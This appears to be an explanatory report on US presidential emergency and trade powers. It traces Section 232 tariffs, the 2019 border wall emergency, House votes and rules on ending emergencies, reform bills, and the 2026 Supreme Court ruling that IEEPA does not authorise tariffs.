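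In December 2025 Congress moved these controls into ordinary law by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act gives the Treasury its own authority to prohibit such investments or require notice of them, and 450 days to write new rules. It adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries. Rivalry with China over technology is a lasting condition, so by Corwin's test the controls belong in a statute, and Congress took 28 months to write one. They will no longer lapse if a president fails to declare each August that the emergency continues.

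## Section 232 tariffs, from oil imports to steel, cars and furniture

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. He does not have to declare a national emergency, so the annual renewals and six-monthly reviews of the National Emergencies Act do not apply. For 55 years presidents used the section seldom, and nearly always for oil. By December 2026 they had used it for steel, cars, kitchen cabinets, medicines and drones.

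### From an investigation to a tariff

The head of any department, or any "interested party" such as a steel company, may ask Commerce to investigate a product, and Commerce can also start an investigation itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) sets out what happens next:

1. Commerce consults the Defense Department and reports to the president within 270 days. It has to take public comments only if it considers them "appropriate".
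2. If Commerce finds no threat, the matter ends. If it finds one, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do.
3. He then has 15 days to put any action into effect, and he must give Congress his reasons in writing within 30 days of deciding.
4. If he negotiates with other countries and has no agreement after 180 days, or the agreement does not work, the section requires him to take further action.

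This timetable sets no end date for tariffs, because the president chooses how long each tariff lasts. In 1980 Congress gave itself a way to override him on petroleum imports, but not on other imports.

Section 232 does not define "national security". It lists factors for the secretary and the president to consider, beginning with what the armed forces will need and whether domestic industry can supply it. They must also recognise the "close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security" and consider how foreign competition affects "the economic welfare of individual domestic industries". Unemployment, falling government revenue and lost skills or investment all count if imports cause them. An industry that is losing customers to foreign rivals can therefore make a case even if the armed forces buy little from it. Much of the law's later use is better explained by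 this broad drafting than by function creep.

### Oil, and the ruling on licence fees

Congress passed the first version of the power in 1955, after producers of coal, oil, lead and zinc told its committees that imports were hurting them. In 1959 President Eisenhower used a revised version to set quotas on imported oil, hoping to encourage domestic production and refining. Demand grew faster than domestic supply, so the next three presidents had to raise the quotas. In 1973 President Nixon replaced them with licence fees on each imported barrel.

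President Ford wanted higher fees. The Treasury secretary, who was then responsible for these investigations, opened one on 4 January 1975 and reported on 14 January, without a public hearing. Ford then imposed a further fee of $1 a barrel. It rose to $2 in June, and he dropped it the following January.

Eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued. They accepted that the president could impose quotas but argued that he could not charge fees. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). The statute allowed the president to "adjust" imports, and the justices saw no reason to limit that word to quantities. They also relied on the 1955 debates, in which Senator Eugene Millikin, a sponsor, told colleagues that the president could use "tariffs, quotas, import taxes or other methods of import restriction". The justices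 did not think Congress had handed over too much of its power, since the president could act only after a finding and only as far as he judged necessary to remove the threat.

Unlike Nixon's surcharge under TWEA, tariffs under Section 232 were not a new instrument, because a sponsor of the law had named them in advance. The change after 2017 was that the government found threats more often and in a wider range of imports.

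| Period | Investigations | Threat found |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1995 | 24 | 8 |
| 1995 to 2016 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 to January 2021 | 7 | 6 |
| January 2021 to January 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| January 2025 to October 2026 | 11 completed | 11 |

The table combines the Congressional Research Service's figures with two cases that ended in October 2026. The first row includes some "related actions" that were not full investigations. Eight of the nine findings before 2017 concerned petroleum. The ninth concerned machine tools, and the government responded by persuading other countries to limit their exports. The president took no action after the 1999 finding on petroleum.

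Since 2017 Commerce has found a threat in 18 of 19 completed investigations, compared with 9 of 26 before then. Recent administrations may have mostly investigated products on which they already wanted to act, which would explain part of the increase. But an investigation that almost always finds a threat does little to check a president who wants that finding.

### Steel, cars and the products that followed

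In January 2018 the Commerce Department reported that steel imports were "weakening our internal economy", a phrase from the statute, and harming an industry the military needed. In March President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which President Biden kept.

The finding on cars took longer to lead to a tariff. In 2019 Commerce concluded that imported cars and parts threatened national security. Trump agreed, but ordered negotiations instead of a tariff, and his administration did not publish the report. That December Congress passed a law requiring publication within 30 days, but the report came out only in 2021, under Biden. In March 2025 Trump, back in office, relied on the six-year-old finding to announce a 25% tariff on cars and parts.

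By November 2025, the tariffs also covered copper, timber, furniture, trucks and buses, and the government was investigating nine other kinds of product (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, 2025).

| Products | Tariff | Began or signed |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium | 25% and 10%, both 50% from June 2025 | March 2018 |
| Cars and parts | 25% | April and May 2025 |
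| Copper products | 50% | August 2025 |
| Softwood timber | 10% | October 2025 |
| Upholstered furniture, kitchen cabinets | 25% | October 2025 |
| Medium and heavy trucks; buses | 25%; 10% | November 2025 |
| Certain advanced chips | 25% | January 2026 |
| Patented medicines and ingredients | New tariff announced in April 2026 | From 31 July 2026 |
| Polysilicon products | 15%, plus minimum prices | August 2026 |
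| Drones and components | Up to 100% | August 2026 |

The last three rows date from after February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect Section 232. Mondaq's *New Section 232 Tariff Measures on Steel, Aluminum, Copper and Pharmaceutical Imports* describes the order on medicines. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026) covers the order on polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels, and PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update* (2026) covers the order on drones. The administration had opened all three investigations in 2025, so losing the IEEPA tariffs at most gave it more reason to act on them.

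Three other findings in 2026 led to talks and no immediate tariff: commercial aircraft and jet engines in July, wind turbines in October, and robotics and industrial machinery on 28 October (The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026)). A finding on critical minerals had the same result in January. Officials must report on the robotics talks by about 26 April 2027, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), and the president has reserved the option of tariffs. Importers have reason to take that option seriously after what happened with cars.

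The chip tariff began as a narrow measure that the administration tied to export licences for sales to China. It covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 but exempts those for American data centres. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* that, as of late November, the administration had not announced a much broader chip tariff.

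### How a tariff on steel reaches finished goods

Section 232 lets the president adjust imports of an article "and its derivatives", meaning goods made from it. Trump first used this provision for metals in January 2020, when he extended the tariffs to products such as nails, tacks and staples. He reasoned that foreign mills had lost American customers because of the steel tariff and were selling instead to foreign nail makers, who could still ship to the United States tariff-free. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026) counts 13 new product codes in that round.

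In February 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to set up an "inclusions" process through which American companies could ask for tariffs on more products. During his first term and under Biden, companies could apply to have products excluded, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Current Status of Trump Section 232 Tariffs* (2025). The first inclusions round, which ended in August 2025, added more than 400 product codes to the tariffs. Tariffs granted this way tend to lead to requests for more. For example, a steel tariff raises costs for an American shelving manufacturer, whose foreign competitors still buy cheap steel, so the manufacturer has a good reason to ask for a tariff on shelving.

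By early 2026 the list included codes for milk, soap and some foods, apparently because they came in metal containers. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues New Section 232 Tariff Orders*, a proclamation of 2 April removed those codes. It also changed how importers calculate the duty, with large effects on some goods.

Suppose a company imports a machine worth $10,000 that contains $2,000 of foreign steel, and ignore all other customs duties. Under the rules of August 2025, it paid 50% on the steel alone:

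- 50% × $2,000 = $1,000.

Since 6 April 2026 the tariff has applied to the whole value of the product. Many derivatives fall under a 25% rate, so if this machine is one of them:

- 25% × $10,000 = $2,500.

The bill has more than doubled even though the rate has halved. Under these two rates, the bill rises for any product whose metal makes up less than half its value and falls for the rest. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Resets Section 232 Metals Tariffs* (2026) reports that many products are exempt if the metal is under 15% of their weight, and that some industrial and electrical equipment is taxed at only 15% until the end of 2027. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) defended the switch to full value as a way to stop importers from declaring an "artificially low foreign price". Underdeclaring is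 a real problem when the duty depends on the declared value of the steel inside a machine, but solving it does not require a tariff on the parts that are not steel.

The April proclamation also ended the inclusions process. Commerce and the US Trade Representative can still add products by joint decision, and Trump himself added aluminium printing plates and steel racks in June. In August Commerce asked for comments on adding more.

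### Why the courts did not stop it

After *Algonquin*, the two main arguments left to importers were that the section was unconstitutional and that the president had missed its deadlines. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, rejected both.

The plaintiffs in *American Institute for International Steel* (2020) argued that Section 232 was unconstitutional because Congress had given away its power over tariffs without setting real limits. The court held that *Algonquin* had already settled the question, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

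*Transpacific Steel* (2021) concerned whether a president could raise a tariff after the deadline in Section 232 had passed. The section gives a president 105 days from receiving the Commerce report to decide and act, but Trump doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50% in August 2018, seven months after the report. The court upheld the increase because his first proclamation had met the deadline and the increase counted as part of the continuing plan it announced. Under that plan, Commerce would monitor imports and tell him if he needed to do more.

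The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023) took this further. A nail importer had challenged the 2020 tariff on derivatives, and a lower court had struck it down because it came too late, two years after the steel report. The appeals court reversed, holding that the president may add derivatives to an existing plan and that Commerce need not have investigated them. Importers also complained that the government had kept its updated figures out of the record, but the judges said they could not review the president's factual findings anyway. They would step in only for a clear misreading of the statute, a significant breach of procedure or an action outside the power Congress had delegated. Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Section 232 Steel Appeal* (2023) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review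 the decision in October 2023.

In *USP Holdings*, the Federal Circuit had already ruled that the threat need not be "imminent" (Crowell & Moring's *Top International Trade Rulings of 2023 So Far* (2023)).

Together, these decisions leave the deadlines with little force. A president who meets them once, and writes in his first proclamation that he may do more later, can keep raising and extending a tariff for years. The Federal Circuit's reading is not unreasonable, because foreign sellers do adapt and could easily get around a plan that nobody could adjust. The judges also wrote that a finding or objective might become too stale to support new measures, though they saw no such problem after two years. The 2025 car tariffs, which rest on a 2019 finding, look like a much better test of that limit.

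### The case for the tariffs

The government's argument is about what the country could produce in a long war or if foreign supplies stopped. Factories that lose money close, and reopening a steel mill takes more than a few weeks. In 2018 Commerce concluded that steelmakers needed to run at 80% of capacity to stay profitable and keep investing, and it recommended tariffs or quotas to cut imports to about 21% of the market.

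The national security argument is probably strongest for chips. Commerce found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). On robotics, Commerce noted that arms makers use this machinery to build missiles, aircraft and ships, and that equipment from some foreign suppliers could expose sensitive data.

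The administration also says the metals tariffs are working. It expects more than four million tonnes of new steelmaking capacity over two years and cites plans for an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, as the National Herald's *US cuts duties on agricultural machinery while tightening domestic metal rules* reports. Steel imports, not counting derivatives, fell by 21% in value in 2025, which shows the tariffs are keeping steel out, and some of the investment may well be due to them. But the tariffs also raise the cost of building new capacity, because many of the machines needed are imported and contain a lot of metal. The lower rate on industrial equipment until the end of 2027 suggests that the administration recognises this problem.

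Tariffs on furniture are harder to defend. The proclamation on wood products mentioned military housing and the transport of munitions, which gives some support to a tariff on timber but very little to one on sofas. The case for a sofa tariff rests mainly on the statute's reference to the economic welfare of individual industries.

### Exemptions as terms of trade deals

Between 2018 and 2022 the United States negotiated exemptions from the metals tariffs with several countries, some of which accepted quotas in return. In 2023 Biden used the tariffs as a sanction, raising the rate on Russian aluminium to 200% in response to the war in Ukraine. In February 2025 Trump cancelled every country exemption, saying they "undermine" the tariffs' purpose.

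New exceptions for particular countries appeared within months, this time as part of wider trade deals. When the metals tariffs rose to 50% in June 2025, the tariff on British metal stayed at 25% under a US-UK agreement. A year later Trump capped the combined duty on certain machinery at 15% for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and several other partners, unless the ordinary duty was already higher. The US now refunds duty on metal goods that manufacturers use in exports only if the metal comes from one of six named trading partners or from a country with a "final reciprocal trade agreement" (Mondaq's *New Section 232 Presidential Proclamations Dramatically Restructure Tariffs on Metals*).

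According to UDN, Taiwan has negotiated terms for the broad chip tariff that does not exist yet, with no duty within a quota and at most 15% above it. Companies can bargain too, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that firms that commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

Some of this fits the statute well. Section 232 provides for negotiations, a promise to build a chip factory in Arizona does reduce dependence on imports, and metal from an ally is arguably less of a risk than metal from a rival. But if reliability in wartime decided the rates, Canada should have one of the lowest. It is a neighbouring NATO ally that supplied 43% of American aluminium imports and 18% of steel imports by value in 2025. Instead, most Canadian steel and aluminium is taxed at the full 50%, and in August 2026,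 during a wider trade dispute, Trump announced on social media that he would raise the tariff on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50% on 1 January 2027.

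## The 2019 border wall emergency and the failure of Congress to end it

In 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, although less than half of the money required one. Both houses of Congress voted twice to end the emergency, but it lasted until he left office.

### Where the money came from

In December 2018 Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall. Congress refused, and parts of the federal government shut down for 35 days. In February 2019 Congress passed a budget with $1.375 billion for border fencing. Trump signed it on 15 February and declared a national emergency the same day, telling reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

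A White House fact sheet listed nearly $8.1 billion for the wall, from four sources:

| Source | Amount | Did it need the emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Money Congress had just approved for fencing | $1.375 billion | No |
| Treasury fund of seized assets | $601 million | No |
| Defense Department support for counter-drug work | $2.5 billion | No |
| Military construction budget | $3.6 billion | Yes |

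The counter-drug money came through a law that lets the Defense Department build fences for other agencies across smuggling routes. The department did not have $2.5 billion in that account, so it moved the money from other parts of its budget. The annual defence spending law allows such transfers only for "unforeseen military requirements", and never for an item that Congress has denied.

The Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Legality of the Wall Is Not Primarily a National Emergency Question* therefore argued that Trump could build most of his wall even if opponents won every argument against the emergency. The four sums support this, since about $4.5 billion of the money did not depend on the emergency. The administration planned further transfers in 2020, and the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers* put the total at $15.3 billion, 87% of it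 from the Defense Department.

### How a wall became military construction

The $3.6 billion depended on section 2808 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. It lets the defence secretary build projects that Congress has not authorised if they meet four conditions:

1. The president has declared war or a national emergency that "requires use of the armed forces".
2. The project is "military construction".
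3. The project is necessary to support that use of the armed forces.
4. The money comes from military construction funds that the department has not yet committed to other projects.

According to FAS's *Can the Defense Department Build a Border Wall?* (2019), Presidents George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush had both used emergency construction powers for military projects overseas. Using them to build a barrier inside the United States for the Border Patrol, a civilian agency, was new.

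The administration argued that the wall met the first and third conditions because troops were already helping the Border Patrol and barriers would let commanders concentrate those troops where they were most useful. The second condition was harder to meet because the law defines military construction as work on a "military installation", which can be a base, a camp or some "other activity" under a military department's control. The government put land along the route under the Army's control and assigned it to Fort Bliss, a Texas base that was hundreds of miles from some of the land. In September 2019 the defence secretary approved 11 barrier projects and postponed 127 other military projects to pay for them.

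The argument about troops was rather circular. The soldiers were at the border to help a civilian agency, and the government then justified a wall for that agency as support for the soldiers. It is less clear whether the crossings were an emergency. People had been crossing the border illegally for decades, but Border Patrol arrests there more than doubled in the 2019 fiscal year, to about 850,000. Trump's remark that he did not need to declare an emergency suggests that he mainly wanted the money sooner than Congress would provide it.

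### Two resolutions and two vetoes

Members of Congress used the National Emergencies Act's fast track against the emergency twice in 2019.

| | First resolution | Second resolution |
|---|---|---|
| House vote | 245–182, 26 February | 236–174, 27 September |
| Senate vote | 59–41, 14 March | 54–41, 25 September |
| Veto | 15 March | 15 October |
| Vote to override | House, 248–181, 26 March | Senate, 53–36, 17 October |

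The first override attempt fell 38 votes short of two thirds, and the second fell seven short. Under the Act's original text, before *Chadha*, the Senate's vote on 14 March would have ended the emergency after 27 days, six months before the defence secretary approved the projects that depended on it.

Twelve Republican senators voted for the first resolution, a substantial revolt against a president of their own party. The Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* argues that Congress can make an emergency more politically damaging for the president by forcing a veto. That may be true, but Trump vetoed two resolutions in 2019 and continued building the wall.

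### The courts and the end of the emergency

Opponents of the wall first had to show that they could sue, because American courts generally do not hear people whose only complaint is how the government spends money. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let several states and the Sierra Club, an environmental group whose members used land along the route, sue. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled in December 2020 that El Paso County could not, partly because it considered a general loss of tax revenue too indirect a harm. In Washington, a district judge ruled that the House of Representatives could not sue to protect its own power over spending, and an appeals court reversed him more than a year later, in September 2020.

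In June 2019 a judge in California barred the government from spending the $2.5 billion of counter-drug money on parts of the wall. On 26 July the Supreme Court suspended his order while the appeals continued. In a brief explanation, the justices said the government had made a "sufficient showing at this stage" that the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the limits on transfers. The ruling did not concern the emergency, because this money did not depend on it.

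The Ninth Circuit eventually ruled against the government on both sums. In June 2020 it held that the transfers were unlawful because the wall was not an unforeseen need and Congress had refused to fund it. In October it held that section 2808 did not cover the 11 projects, because the government had not shown that the troops needed the barriers and because assigning distant land to Fort Bliss did not make it a military installation.

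By then the rulings had little practical effect. The Supreme Court had refused in July 2020 to lift its suspension, and other courts had suspended the orders against the military construction money, so crews kept working. When Trump left office, the government had built about 450 miles of barrier with money from all sources, most of it replacing older fences.

President Biden ended the emergency on 20 January 2021 and paused construction. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case about the transfers, but it cancelled the hearing. In July 2021 it set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment without deciding who was right. The Court never ruled on section 2808. Trump declared a new emergency at the border on his first day back in office in January 2025 and invoked section 2808 again.

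### The tariff emergencies and the House clock

In 2025 Trump declared several emergencies under IEEPA and used them to impose tariffs. Members of Congress tried to end those concerning Canada, Brazil and trade with most of the world.

| Emergency | Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | April 2025 | Senate, 51–48 in favour | The House did not vote on it |
| Global trade | April 2025 | Senate, 49–49 | Failed |
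| Brazil | Autumn 2025 | House, 200–198 to set it aside | Stayed in committee |
| Brazil | October 2025 | Senate, 52–48 in favour | The House did not vote on it |
| Canada | October 2025 | Senate, 50–46 in favour | The House did not vote on it |
| Global trade | October 2025 | Senate, 51–47 in favour | The House did not vote on it |
| Canada | February 2026 | House, 219–211 in favour | Went to the Senate |

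None of the four resolutions that the Senate passed reached the president, so he did not have to veto any of them. The Act's fast track depends on a count of calendar days, which House Republicans had stopped. In March 2025 they adopted a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count under the relevant section of the Act, as the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* explains.

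The rule covered the Canadian emergency. In April they adopted a similar rule for the global tariffs, under which each day until 30 September "shall not constitute a calendar day".

Party leaders put these clauses into rules, the resolutions that set the terms of debate for unrelated bills. Members normally vote with their party on rules. In September 2025 the leaders needed a third such rule, and six Republicans nearly defeated it. Three changed their votes after Speaker Mike Johnson promised an earlier end date, and the House adopted the rule by 213 to 211, according to Roll Call. The next day the House moved the end date from 31 March to 31 January 2026.

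On 10 February 2026 Johnson tried again to stop the count of days, this time until the end of July. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the text "literally says a day is not a day", as Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reports. He and two other Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the rule. The next day the House voted to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour. During the vote, Trump warned that any Republican who opposed tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come Election time", according to CBS News' *House votes to rescind Trump's Canada tariffs, with 6 Republicans joining Democrats*. Johnson said the president could veto the resolution anyway.

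Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which removed the main reason to pursue the resolution. A new House resolution against the global emergency, introduced on 17 February, had made no progress by April, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Joint Resolution 150* (2026).

The clock rule protected the president at less political risk to his allies than a veto. To sustain a veto, he needs a third of one house to vote openly to keep the emergency. To stop the clock, his allies needed only a narrow majority on a procedural vote that few voters would notice. The February vote suggests that at least some members who went along with the rule would not have defended the tariffs themselves.

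### Expiry unless Congress approves

The main proposal for reform is the 30-day limit that the Brennan Center supports. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), in August 2026. It would work like this:

- A new emergency ends after 30 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.
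- The resolution must also list the powers that Congress approves, and members can strike powers from the list.
- An approved emergency lasts a year, and each renewal needs another vote.
- If Congress does not approve, the president may not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.
- When an emergency ends, agencies must return any diverted money that they have not yet committed.
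- If an attack or other emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days start when it first convenes.

Committees would have ten days to act on a resolution of approval, and senators could not block a vote by prolonging debate. The bill leaves each house free to change its own procedures, but suspending the deadline for a vote would no longer help the president, because an emergency would expire without one.

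Under this bill, the 2019 border emergency would have ended on 17 March 2019, because the House had already voted against the emergency. The Defense Department would probably not have spent the $3.6 billion, which it did not assign to projects until September. The bill would not have affected the other $4.5 billion.

Support for the idea crosses party lines. In *The Constitution and Emergencies*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo and Larkin (2023) accuse presidents of both parties of using emergencies to pursue political agendas they could not otherwise carry out. The left-leaning Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed POGO's 2019 letter, *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*. The signatories argued that 30 days would let the president act quickly while giving Congress a real check.

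One serious objection is that a hostile majority in either house could demand something unrelated in return for approving a genuine emergency, much as parties already do with budget deadlines. The ban on declaring the same emergency again would give that majority more leverage. Another serious objection is that a friendly majority might approve almost anything in the first month of a crisis, much as Congress rushed through Roosevelt's banking powers in 1933. The yearly votes would help with this second problem, because members would have to vote again after the initial alarm had passed.

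The bill's largest gap is that it exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, which account for most of those in force. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, defends the exemption, arguing that IEEPA raises special issues and needs separate legislation. Without the exemption, Congress would have to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes every year, and a missed vote could release a hostile government's assets. But in the Office of Rep. Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), Cohen complains that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect. That is the Iran emergency, which rests on IEEPA, so his own bill would exempt it. The tariff emergencies of 2025 would probably have been exempt too. The 2019 version of the bill expressly barred tariffs under IEEPA, but the 2026 text has no such clause.

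Earlier versions got through committees but did not become law. A Senate committee approved one by 12 votes to 2 in July 2019, and a House committee approved another in September 2024. The 2026 bill went to three House committees, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Other members have proposed similar bills, including the House's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*, which also sets a 30-day limit.

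A Democratic majority takes over the House in January 2027. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin urges Congress to use the opportunity to limit these powers. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want short expiry dates, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Trump could veto any such law, so its supporters may have to attach it to a spending bill he wants, as Congress did with the Guantánamo limits in 2011.

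## The 2025 emergency tariffs and the Supreme Court ruling against them

No president used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the law's first 47 years. In 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. He could do so until 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

### The orders

On 1 February 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, in response to illegal drugs coming into the country. On 2 April he declared a separate emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits and announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly all trading partners, regardless of existing trade agreements. Dozens of those partners faced higher rates.

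He could change the rates whenever he liked. Most Chinese goods went from a 10% tariff to 145% in just over two months:

| Date of order, 2025 | Drug tariff | Reciprocal tariff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 10% | none | 10% |
| Early March | 20% | none | 20% |
| 2 April | 20% | 34% | 54% |
| 8 April | 20% | 84% | 104% |
| 9 April | 20% | 125% | 145% |

He later suspended the highest rates on China, and in November he exempted beef, coffee, tea and fruit from the reciprocal tariffs.

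Trump also imposed tariffs under other emergencies, including some on Brazil and India (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). In July 2025 he added 40 percentage points to the tariff on many Brazilian goods. In the order, he objected to Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and to Brazilian judges' orders to American social media companies. In August he put an extra tariff on India for buying Russian oil. He lowered the tariffs on India in February 2026 because, according to the US government, India had promised to stop buying it.

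The United States has run a goods deficit every year since the mid-1970s, so "persistent" was accurate but hardly suggested the "unusual and extraordinary" threat that IEEPA requires. The Brazilian order is the clearest example of drift in purpose, since Trump taxed American importers to influence a criminal trial in another country.

### What earlier courts had allowed

The government had some reason to expect to win. In *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals upheld Nixon's surcharge under TWEA. The government argued that when Congress repeated TWEA's words in IEEPA two years later, it adopted that court's reading of them.

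But the court had approved only a capped tariff that Nixon had called temporary. The importers who lost did not appeal to the Supreme Court, so the justices never had to decide whether *Yoshida* was right.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. To carry it out, President Reagan suspended lawsuits that Americans had brought against Iran in American courts. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorise this, but upheld the suspension because of the "general tenor" of Congress's laws and because presidents had long settled such claims without Congress objecting. The justices said several times that their decision was narrow, but a president could still cite it as a case in which the Court had overlooked a gap in the text during a foreign crisis.

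In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold tighter limits on what American travellers could spend in Cuba. The Treasury had imposed the limits under the TWEA embargo, which Congress had preserved in 1977. The travellers who sued argued that because such spending had been legal on the cut-off date, 1 July 1977, the president now had to declare a new emergency under IEEPA to forbid it. The majority disagreed because the general embargo had been in force on that date and the permission to travel was only an exception to it. The majority also deferred to the president's judgement on foreign policy.

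### How the tariffs stayed in force for a year

Two small businesses, including the educational toy company Learning Resources, sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. Both groups won in May 2025.

In August the Federal Circuit agreed with the trade court by seven votes to four. The majority held that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven would have held that it authorised no tariffs at all.

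The lower courts put their rulings on hold while the government appealed, so importers had to keep paying the tariffs. The Supreme Court heard the cases in November and decided them 384 days after the first tariff order and almost nine months after the first ruling against the government. That was quick for a case of this size, but 384 days is more than twice the 150-day limit on tariffs under Section 122, the law Congress wrote for emergency surcharges.

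### What six justices agreed on

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government's case depended on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation", which are separated by 16 others.

None of the nine verbs in IEEPA's list refers to tariffs or duties, but the government argued that "regulate" covered them. Roberts replied that Congress often gives officials a power to regulate, yet the government could not find one law in which that power included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the Act covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

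The government's most intuitive argument was that a president who may ban a product should also be able to take a milder step, such as taxing it. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of measure because it raises money for the Treasury from American importers. The other powers in the list restrict or control dealings in foreign property.

The majority gave the earlier cases little weight. *Yoshida* was one "expressly limited opinion" from a specialised lower court, too little to give "regulate" a settled meaning before 1977. *Dames & Moore* did not involve tariffs, and Roberts thought it favoured the importers, if anything, because the justices in 1981 had read IEEPA's text closely. He also distinguished *Algonquin*, the 1976 decision on oil fees under Section 232, because that section has broader wording than IEEPA and mentions duties.

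Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, wrote separately that an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case. She paired the Act's nine verbs with the 11 kinds of transaction they apply to, which gives 99 possible actions. On the government's reading, "regulate importation" would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue. She added that when Congress does let a president set tariffs, it limits the rate or the duration or requires an investigation first. A president who could use IEEPA instead would never have to follow those limits.

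Justice Jackson also relied on the 1941 committee reports on TWEA and similar 1977 reports on IEEPA. Most of her colleagues are more reluctant to use such reports.

### Does the major questions doctrine apply in an emergency?

Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear language from Congress before they accept that it delegated a power of vast economic or political significance. Roberts applied the doctrine to IEEPA, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

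The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting how many IEEPA emergencies were still in force. The stakes were also very large. The government itself claimed the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and had helped secure trade deals worth up to $15 trillion.

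The Court had already rejected a similar argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A 2003 law let the education secretary "waive or modify" the rules on student loans during a national emergency, and the Biden administration tried to use the COVID-19 emergency to cancel about $430 billion of debt. Six justices held that the law did not authorize the cancellation. During the pandemic the Court also blocked a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers and a nationwide ban on evictions, which health officials had based on a power to prevent the spread of disease.

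The six justices in the *Nebraska* majority split three to three over the tariffs in 2026. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito thought it did not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress usually means to give the president more discretion there. The three liberal justices, who had dissented in *Nebraska*, still rejected the doctrine but found the tariffs unlawful without it. Kavanaugh therefore counted six justices who would not apply it to a foreign affairs law.

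| Opinion | Justices in full agreement | Are the tariffs lawful under IEEPA? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, and the government fails it |
| Kagan | Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Not needed |
| Kavanaugh | Thomas, Alito | Yes | Does not apply to foreign affairs; the government would pass it anyway |

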